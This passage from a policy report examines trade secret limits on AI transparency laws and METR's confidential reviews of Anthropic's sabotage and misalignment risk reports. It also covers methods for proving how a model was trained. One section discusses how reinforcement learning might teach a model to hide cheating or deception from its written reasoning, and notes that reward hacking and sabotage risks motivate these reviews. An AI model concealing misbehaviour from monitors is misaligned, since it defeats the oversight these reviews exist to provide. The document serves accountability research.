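AB 2013 has no trade secret exemption, which is central to xAI's complaint. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, which avoids a similar dispute. Sokhansanj describes SB 53's provision as a "safety valve" that makes the law less open to constitutional challenge, though it may also make the disclosures less informative.

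One criticism of trade secret exemptions is that developers can use them to withhold almost anything. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examined bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois while they were still drafts. The legal definition of a trade secret is broad, and in AI it could cover system prompts, research ideas, knowledge of methods that failed, and even the fact that a company is working on a capability. Companies in other industries have claimed trade secret protection for the chemicals used in fracking, the diversity of their workforces, and the algorithms that help judges choose sentences.

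A legitimate redaction can still leave the public unable to judge a risk. Suppose a company relies on a new tuning method to stop its model from helping with weapons. If a rival could reproduce the method from a short description, the company could redact the whole description from its safety framework. Readers would know that a safeguard exists but not how it works or how it might fail. Another company might redact information because it is embarrassing, using a plausible trade secret claim that nobody is likely to challenge.

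The drafts included some checks on redactions. Companies had to describe and justify what they removed, as far as they could without revealing it, and SB 53 as passed also requires them to keep the removed material for five years. All the drafts except California's let officials ask for the full version, and the Illinois and Michigan bills required a yearly outside audit that would also check compliance with the redaction rules. But Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle questionable claims. None of the bills required officials to review redactions or gave them a procedure for contesting one.

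Hattingh suggests two changes. First, a company should not be able to withhold a trade secret that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk. Second, it should have to send its redactions to the attorney general, who could reject them after hearing the company's side. Both have precedents. Pennsylvania can require disclosure of information about storage tanks that affects public health, even if it is a trade secret. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals let officials challenge a secrecy claim and let the public petition them to do so.

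Legislators also have a reason to act early, because takings cases depend on what a company could reasonably expect. A law that always exempts trade secrets from disclosure today may strengthen a company's case against a stricter law later. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, the court inferred that tobacco companies could reasonably expect to keep their ingredients secret because they had long been allowed to, although no state had explicitly promised them secrecy.

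Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) responds to an industry association's argument that developers' trade secrets need protection "at all costs". It explains that European law raises two questions. The first is whether the information is a trade secret at all. A dataset that anyone can download is not, and a summary of a secret dataset may not be either, because a rival can't rebuild the data from it. The second is whether the public interest outweighs the secrecy, since the EU's directive on trade secrets expressly allows laws that require disclosure in the public interest.

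In the flattery example, this test would probably protect the sixty-to-forty votes on thousands of pairs of answers, which cost money to collect. The phrase "warm and supportive" would be hard to defend as a secret with commercial value, because any competitor could think of it. But it is hard to find someone other than the developer to apply the test.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's highest court dealt with that problem in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator had refused a customer because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found she could not be relied on to pay about ten euros a month. The EU's data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency told her very little and claimed the rest was a trade secret.

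The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the agency had used her data to reach its result. The agency could not meet this requirement by handing her a complicated formula, but it might by telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

The court also held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person can see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule.

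The judgment applies to people affected by certain automated decisions based on their personal data. It gives nobody a general right to see how a developer tuned its model. If a bank used a language model to reject loan applications, a rejected applicant might be able to use the judgment to find out why, but a researcher could not use it to find out why the same model flatters people.

The procedure from the Austrian case could still work for tuning records. Under SB 53, a developer marks a passage as secret, usually without further review. Under the Austrian procedure, the developer would have to show the passage to an official, who could release the annotators' guidelines and withhold the reward weights. The official would need to understand reinforcement learning well enough to tell which of the two a rival could use. Shen and colleagues warn in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*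 that US state governments have little of that expertise.

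## Can outside inspectors see tuning secrets and still report freely?

Under the Austrian procedure, an official reads the disputed material and decides how much of it anyone else can see. AI developers have begun to make similar arrangements by private agreement. In a confidential inspection, a developer shows outsiders material it keeps from the public, and the outsiders publish a judgement about it. Someone inspecting the flattering model from the first section could read the annotators' guidelines and the exact weight of each reward signal. Without revealing the weights to competitors, the inspector could then report publicly that the company had rewarded approval heavily enough to make flattery likely.

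Readers can't check such a judgement, so they have to trust that the inspector saw enough and could write freely. The best evidence on both points comes from METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's safety reports since 2025 and usually publishes the terms it worked under.

### METR's reviews and their terms

METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 with OpenAI's help. Lucas Sato of METR later said the published version left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said none of this had affected METR's conclusions.

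METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed in October. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own, which it called sabotage. It gave METR an unredacted copy of its report and an internal review of that report, and answered METR's questions in writing and in interviews. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its review to Anthropic before publication, but Anthropic changed nothing.

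Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in Anthropic's own report. The redactions covered how the company filters training data, how it trains its models and how the models differ between generations. METR thought the redactions struck a reasonable balance, because the details would plausibly help competitors and add little to the public's understanding.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. This time Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review and could also veto the entire review. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and could say throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed if a veto had kept it from being published.

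Anthropic removed five passages from its own report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR accepted all five removals on balance, but noted that one of the passages labelled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR also noted that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

METR (2026) published separate reviews of Anthropic's first draft and its revision, and recommends reading the first review. An appendix to the second review lists the two significant and six minor criticisms that the revision addressed, so readers can see what the outsiders changed.

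METR can be blunt under such terms. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automating AI research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. But a company can also withhold a great deal by summarising evidence instead of publishing it. Anthropic's report relied heavily on private evidence that it only summarised, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published that evidence.

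The same month, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the study silently at any point before it approved the use of its information.

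In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes returned to the older arrangement for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither.

METR got its closest look inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there for more than eleven weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. The study examined the speed of research, not tuning.

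Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

| Engagement | What METR could see | Developer's rights over METR's text | Redactions |
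|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, interviews | Review before publication | None in METR's text; small ones in Anthropic's report |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and a veto | One point rephrased in METR's text; five passages in Anthropic's report |
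| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Four companies' most capable internal models, raw reasoning, other private information | Redaction and silent exit; no approval of the report | Some supporting details |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Redaction and a veto | None |
| Research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal measurements, forecasts, about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

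The inspectors who saw the most could therefore publish the smallest share of their best evidence. Their subject probably explains much of this, since a chart of how quickly Anthropic's training methods are improving would interest any competitor. Inspectors of tuning could have the same difficulty publishing evidence from datasets and reward weights, but much less difficulty with annotators' guidelines or a launch memo.

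The November work still gave the public information that Anthropic had left out. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite, calling it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

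### What METR learned about tuning

METR made its most useful discovery about tuning through a checklist of assumptions that it asked Anthropic to confirm at the start of the 2025 review. One assumption was that no reward had directly penalised the model for reasoning about deception, reward hacking or other misbehaviour. Another was that earlier checkpoints had not tried to make their test results misleading.

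Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic apparently hadn't known the answer before METR's follow-up, and no test of the finished model would have settled the question. Anthropic revised parts of its report and later published some information about the issue in its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5.

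The correction mattered to METR's argument. Anthropic had reasoned that Opus 4 would struggle to hide a bad motive on a complex task without planning the deception in its written reasoning. METR replied that reinforcement learning could teach a model to leave such thoughts out. Anthropic had trained against the cheating it caught, which might make a model cheat less or hide its cheating better. As evidence that the model was cheating less, Anthropic pointed out that mentions of cheating in its reasoning had fallen at the same rate as cheating in its code. METR found this unconvincing because it isn't obvious how the two rates would compare in a model learning to conceal its cheating.

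Readers still don't know how strong the pressure was or what it penalised, because Anthropic's answers to the checklist remain secret. METR could do little to verify them. It got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, but interviewed only one before publishing. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist.

The March 2026 review of Opus 4.6 also made some information about tuning public. Anthropic had scanned its reinforcement learning environments for incentives to seek power or pursue sweeping changes to the world. METR at first considered the information about these scans seriously inadequate, but reduced its objection to a minor one after Anthropic privately shared more results and details of human checks. The public learned that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the environments and that people at Anthropic had done a basic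 check of those. This is useful to outsiders interested in tuning, and it is hard to see how it could help a rival.

Some explanations given to reviewers in confidence stayed private. Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research, and METR wanted to know why. Anthropic explained the cause in confidence, and METR dropped its objection. Readers know that the explanation satisfied METR, but not whether the cause was new training examples, a different reward or something else.

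The only change Anthropic required in METR's own text also concerned training. METR had to be vaguer about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in scale and training. It could still publish its conclusion that the models plausibly differed too much for the older one's good behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one. Anthropic had argued publicly that the two were similar enough for the comparison to be reassuring. The system worked about as well as anyone could expect in this case, because readers learned that an informed outsider disagreed with the company, and roughly why.

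None of this amounts to an inspection of the tuning record. METR mentions no preference data, annotators' guidelines or reward weights in its accounts of the evidence for the 2025 and March 2026 reviews. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden, pervasive misalignment, but Jurkovic and colleagues had only the report itself when they reviewed that part.

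Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of the material behind the November assessment, which included measurements of reinforcement learning and of the computing power spent in each area of training. These measurements are closer to tuning and would help an inspector judge how fast a company was improving its models. But the inspector would learn little from them about what the company had rewarded the models for, and would have needed different files to look for the phrase "warm and supportive".

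### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the access of an employee. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal, which would have evaluators assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

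On 13 October, however, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that in negotiations, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

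Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

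Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with METR's experience. METR had been reviewing the company's reports for more than a year, yet the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published a week after the Reuters story was still subject to a veto. They had started that review before Anthropic changed its policy, so the company may have been describing its newest agreements. OpenAI's reply is consistent with the ordinary practice of redacting a report, although the word "large" could still allow smaller cuts that nobody mentions.

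Stan also writes that Reuters saw a contract that let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, and that some laboratories were already using it. This would be remarkable, because in each METR engagement in the table the developer could block publication of its confidential information. But Stan doesn't name the laboratories or quote the contract, and such a clause could easily have exceptions, so this is weak evidence that any evaluator can publish a tuning secret over a developer's objection.

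Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company could no longer veto their conclusions. The press coverage may have hurried the announcement, but the talks had apparently shifted before the story appeared.

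Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about training, was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as its own staff did. If that happens, embedded evaluators will be the first outsiders with a realistic chance of tracing a behaviour to a tuning decision.

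Stan reports that OpenAI also intends to let outside groups test models during training. As the study of o3's checkpoints showed, this can reveal a trend that the final version alone would not, and the company could still act on it. But the testers would need permission to report what they found.

### Can inspectors keep a secret?

Developers have some reason to worry about embedded evaluators. As Toner told the Senate, a valuable insight about training may fit into a sentence, which an evaluator could remember and take elsewhere without copying a file.

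Reuters reports that one measure under discussion is having company employees watch the evaluators work. That could discourage evaluators from browsing files unrelated to the assignment. It could also spoil the inspection, since an employee being interviewed might hesitate to contradict the company in front of a colleague. For the 2025 review, Anthropic let METR contact employees privately and interview them one to one.

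Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This seems reasonable for individuals, and it resembles how law firms separate lawyers who act for competing clients. The rule would do more damage if it applied to whole organisations. METR worked with four companies at once on its Frontier Risk Report, and few organisations have the skills to take its place. An evaluator who sees only one company's tuning also has trouble telling whether an odd practice there is standard elsewhere.

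The evaluator's own security also matters, because a group that works for several developers accumulates secrets from all of them. In February 2026, METR (2026) described how it protects these secrets. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see the model's outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR warns them that even saying they do *not* have access to a model can reveal information.

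METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up charges. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. The second attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. It has since spent more on security. The new arrangement at Anthropic may reduce the risk of leaks through an inspector's own systems, because people who work on company equipment in the company's offices have less need to take evidence off-site.

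Protecting secrets well also limits what inspectors can tell the public, though. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers, and to avoid sweeping remarks about what a company can or can't do except in official communications. Those are sensible rules for an organisation that companies have to trust. But they leave inspectors with almost no way to warn anyone except the official report, so the developer's rights over that report matter a great deal.

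### What protects the reader?

METR's main safeguard is the redaction statement. Under the terms of the November assessment, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. Readers therefore knew that most of the best support for a conclusion had been removed, and could give it less weight. Without the statement, they might have assumed that the published figures were all the evidence METR had.

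A redaction statement is less useful when the evaluator decides which cuts are worth mentioning. METR acknowledged that this decision was subjective for the Frontier Risk Report, and that the report didn't mention the removal of some interesting supporting details. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Each omission may have been fair, and METR deserves credit for admitting to them, but readers can't tell how much they softened the report.

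The silent exit could mislead readers more. Suppose ten companies join an assessment and the evaluator finds a serious problem at three of them. If two of those three withdraw before publication, the report covers eight companies and describes a serious problem at one. Readers would put the rate at 12.5 per cent, when it was 30 per cent among the original ten. There is no sign that any company left METR's pilot, but under its terms the public would not have known. METR offered the exit to get companies to take part at all, which is understandable in a first attempt. A later scheme could name the participants at the start.

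Money is a more familiar threat to independence. METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free tokens and used them mostly to analyse data. It has also received access and tokens from other developers. Anthropic does pay Accenture, whose AI arm, Faculty, was its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's stated criteria for independence rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. A large consultancy can probably survive losing one client, but it may still hope for another contract.

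Gyges objects that METR's staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR itself acknowledges, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people for the job and that its authority is worth little because Anthropic can revoke it.

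METR's published criticism of Anthropic partly answers the concern about independence, since a captive evaluator would be unlikely to write that a client's report fails to support its conclusion. But Anthropic could still revoke METR's access. Even though METR can do without Anthropic's money, it needs the company's permission to inspect its systems. An evaluator in that position could report honestly and still avoid the question most likely to end the arrangement.

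Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors are more independent, though, because a bank can't choose them or remove them for asking unwelcome questions. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI selecting their own reviewers, and some warned that without agreed standards or legislation the companies could dictate the terms. The EU's AI Office can already appoint outside experts to examine a model, which is closer to bank supervision than anything the American companies have agreed to. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows about the acceleration of its research.

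A scheme milder than a subpoena could work. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign evaluators for fixed terms, so that no company could pick a friendly evaluator or dismiss a troublesome one early. The assignments would need to cover the tuning record explicitly, or evaluators might again spend their time on other subjects. Access alone wouldn't be enough. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, also stressed evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat.

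Someone would also have to settle disputes over redactions. Under the terms METR has described, it could object to a cut or tell readers about it, but the developer decided what stayed confidential. If a regulator or court could hear these disputes in private, as in the Austrian case, an inspector could appeal the removal of a passage they thought explained a dangerous behavior in the model.

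## Can a developer prove how it tuned a model without revealing the method?

Even a confidential inspection requires a developer to show its secrets to an outsider. Some researchers are working on an alternative in which the developer would keep its tuning record private and give outsiders evidence, from mathematics or secure computer chips, that its statements about the record are true.

Parts of such a proof already work on small models, but none of the methods below can yet verify a full run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model in the first section learned to flatter.

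### A fingerprint for every step

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file of any size. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A company that publishes a file's hash therefore commits itself to the contents without disclosing them. An inspector who later receives the file can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the file since the company published the hash.

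A developer could use hashes to record its tuning like this:

1. Before tuning, it publishes hashes of the starting checkpoint, the training program and the settings.
2. During tuning, it publishes a hash of each batch of data and of each checkpoint it saves. The training between one checkpoint and the next is called a segment.
3. Afterwards, a verifier picks some segments at random. The developer hands over the data and the starting checkpoint for each, and the verifier checks them against the published hashes.
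4. The verifier repeats the training for those segments and compares the results with the checkpoints in the record.

A long run has far too many batches to publish every hash. The developer can instead hash the hashes in pairs and repeat with the results until a single hash remains. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses this structure, called a Merkle tree, to show that one item belongs to a set without revealing the others. For a set of a million items, this takes only about 20 extra hashes.

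Short documents need more protection. A rival who suspected that a guideline said "warm and supportive" could hash likely sentences until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to the document before hashing it.

### How many segments must a verifier check?

Suppose the developer of the flattering model tunes it in 1,000 segments. In ten of them it trains the model on users' thumbs-up clicks, but its record shows ordinary customer-service conversations. A verifier reruns 100 segments at random. It has a 90 per cent chance of skipping any given false segment, so it skips all ten with a probability of about 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, and catches at least one about 65 per cent of the time.

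In general, if *f* of *N* segments are false and the verifier reruns *m* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − f, m) / C(N, m) ≈ 1 − (1 − m/N)^f

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Segments rerun, out of 1,000 | Chance of a catch if 10 are false | Chance of a catch if 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | 65% | 10% |
| 200 | 89% | 20% |
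| 300 | 97% | 30% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 50% |

Rerunning a segment takes about as much computing power as training it did, so a 97 per cent chance of catching this developer would require almost a third of the computing power used for the whole run. Even that much checking would usually miss the clicks if the developer packed them into one segment, so random checks work well only against large lies.

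The developer must also finish its record before it learns which segments the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could compute those segments honestly and fake the rest. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies this rule to proofs about a model's answers. The service seals its record of the computation before the system chooses which parts the service must prove.

### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

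Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed the first well-known scheme of this kind, proof-of-learning, in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. The real owner has checkpoints saved during training, a list of the data used between them, and the other details needed to rerun part of the training, while a thief has only the finished weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggested using the same kind of record to check that a developer had trained only on data from a public trust, but warned that companies might be reluctant to reveal their records.

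A developer that lies about its training is harder to catch than someone who steals a model. Proof-of-learning only has to stop thieves who would use less computing power than the original training took, since anyone willing to use as much could train their own model. A developer that wants to hide its data may be willing to use more. Researchers have also found ways to forge the training records. In the crudest forgery, the developer claims that training happened to start from the finished weights.

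Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set the stricter goal of proving which data produced a model. In their protocol, a random seed computed from the hashes of the whole dataset determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one example would change both, so a developer can't work backwards from a finished model to a harmless-looking dataset that would have produced it.

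They also found a test that requires no retraining. A language model becomes temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, so a verifier can take 1 per cent of the data declared for a segment and check whether the model's predictions of it improved at the right checkpoint. Their new tests add about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training. In experiments on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the tests exposed checkpoints that training hadn't produced and records that joined two separate runs. The temporary improvement also appeared in published models with up to a billion parameters, and was clearer in larger ones.

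The memory test can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know what text to try, but rerunning the segment can. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code equal to 5 per cent of a segment's data. This caused an unusually large change in the weights, which would help a verifier choose that segment to rerun, and the rerun failed to match. But a developer that added a modest amount of data to a few segments could still escape detection. The researchers say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

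This protocol would suit supervised fine-tuning, where the developer has the examples in advance. Choi and colleagues also describe a version for several datasets used one after another, as in a tuning pipeline. The protocol doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model learns from answers it generates during training, and nobody can fix their order beforehand. The protocol also requires the verifier to see the developer's data, weights and code. To limit leaks, Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

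### Open-1B and exact reruns

Rerunning the same training usually gives slightly different weights, because graphics chips split long sums in different ways and the order of addition affects rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 a second time also gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Choi and colleagues therefore accept a near match, which leaves room for a developer to make small changes to the weights.

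The company Gensyn removed this uncertainty for Open-1B, a 1.61-billion-parameter model it released in September 2026. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-1B* how they fixed the order of every sum and made different kinds of processor round numbers the same way. Training on any supported machine therefore gives bit-for-bit identical weights. Gensyn published all the data and code, a hash for each of the 80,957 training steps, and a checkpoint every 100 steps.

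With exact reruns, any mismatch shows that a step is false. Auditors can also share the work, each checking a few steps on their own computer. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 chips, or about 22 minutes of one chip's time. One person with a single chip of the same type would need more than three and a half years to replay the whole run, but a thousand such people could do it in less than a day and a half. If they covered every step, a single false segment could not go unchecked, as it might when auditors replay only a random selection.

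Gensyn's training run for Open-1B was about five times slower than it would have been with optimised software. Partly for that reason, Gensyn trained the model on a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 model, and Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 averages 31.9. Making exact reruns possible slows training much less if everyone uses the same hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put that slowdown at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a Llama model with seven billion parameters. A regulator that owned the same chips as the developer could therefore avoid most of the slowdown.

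Open-1B doesn't show how to keep a method secret, since Gensyn published everything, and it covers only pretraining. But a company could use the same technique for a private tuning run and let inspectors replay it under a confidentiality agreement. Tuning adds one difficulty because a computer can't rerun the human judgements it relies on. In the flattery example, a rerun could prove that the developer trained on the sixty-to-forty votes, but not that annotators voted that way. The company that hired the annotators could sign each batch of votes, which would at least stop the developer from changing them afterwards.

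### Proofs that keep the data hidden

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For one step of tuning, a developer could prove that it has a checkpoint and a batch of data that match two published hashes, and that training the checkpoint on the batch produces a new checkpoint that matches a third hash. The verifier checks the proof without seeing the data or either checkpoint.

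*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds a policy to the statement. The developer declares which examples are allowed and sets quotas. The proof fails if the developer swaps in a forbidden example, skips an update, changes a setting or breaks a quota. The developer of the flattering model could promise that no more than 5 per cent of the training examples would come from clicks, and outsiders could check the promise without reading any conversations.

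These proofs take a lot of computing power. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the system takes about 250 seconds to prove one step on a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 29 days. The system also proves a simplified version of the calculation, because this kind of proof needs exact arithmetic, whereas graphics chips round their results.

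The method in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by ignoring how the developer trained the model. The developer commits to a finished checkpoint, an auditor supplies some text, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint predicts it. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of training steps. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the measured operations take 131 seconds to prove, and the auditor can check the proof in under half a second. An auditor could supply replies that praise hopeless business plans and learn how readily the model would write them, but not which guideline or reward was responsible.

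Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think proofs could cover training at the largest scale if the developer published hashes throughout the run and proved only the steps that an auditor picked later. They estimate this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the developer's training cost for a model with 405 billion parameters, not counting the proofs themselves. An earlier estimate was that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. The new design covers pretraining and leaves reinforcement learning for later. The team expects a usable demonstration to take about three years and lists 13 unsolved problems.

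Hashes alone can't stop a developer from producing a consistent record of a harmless training run while training the real model on other machines. Their proposal would therefore also have an auditor attach a device to a computer cluster's network cables to hash the traffic between machines. The developer would have to prove that its declared training produced that traffic. The device can't see traffic inside a single machine, and it would have to be attached to the cluster that trains the real model.

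### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement identifying it. In principle, a developer could tune a model inside such an area and publish a signed statement with the hashes of the data, the training program and the resulting checkpoint. This would avoid the heavy computation of a zero-knowledge proof.

So far, companies have mostly used this hardware to run finished models. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes servers that can decrypt data only after passing a check that they are trustworthy. Tinfoil (2026), which sells private AI services, ties the weights on its servers to a public hash. Neither system verifies how the model was tuned.

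The receipt is only as trustworthy as the chip and its manufacturer. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, NVIDIA doesn't promise that its H100 chip will withstand sophisticated physical attacks. That may be acceptable to a customer worried about remote hackers, but it is a bigger problem for an inspector, because the developer under inspection may own the building where the chips are. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed specifically for verification are six to ten years away.

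| Method | What it can prove | What stays secret | Cost | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (2021) | The recorded steps lead to the model | Nothing that the verifier checks | Rerunning chosen segments | Small image classifiers |
| Proof-of-training-data (2023) | The model trained on the declared data, apart from small additions | Nothing from the verifier | 1.3% of training, plus any reruns | 1 billion parameters |
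| Open-1B (2026) | Every step of pretraining | Nothing | Training about five times slower | 1.61 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a LoRA step | One step of fine-tuning, in simplified arithmetic | Weights and data | About 250 seconds a step | 13 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof about a checkpoint | How well the model predicts an auditor's text | Weights and training data | 131 seconds for the operations measured | 13 billion |
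| Zero-knowledge design for a whole pretraining run | Sampled steps of the run | Weights, data and architecture | An estimated 2–10% of training, plus the proofs | None yet |
| Secure hardware | A chip ran a stated program on stated files | Weights and data, if the chip holds | Suitable chips and trust in their maker | No tuning run by the companies above |

No method in the table combines secrecy, exactness and a demonstration on a large model. For supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, a company could get most of the benefit today by saving its checkpoints, publishing their hashes and letting a trusted verifier rerun a sample of the training. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the verifier, but they are still too slow for long runs.

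### Which model gave this answer?

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way for a company to commit to a model and then prove that a particular answer came from it. Inference means running a finished model. The proof doesn't show how the developer tuned the model, so it would be just as valid for one tuned to flatter people.

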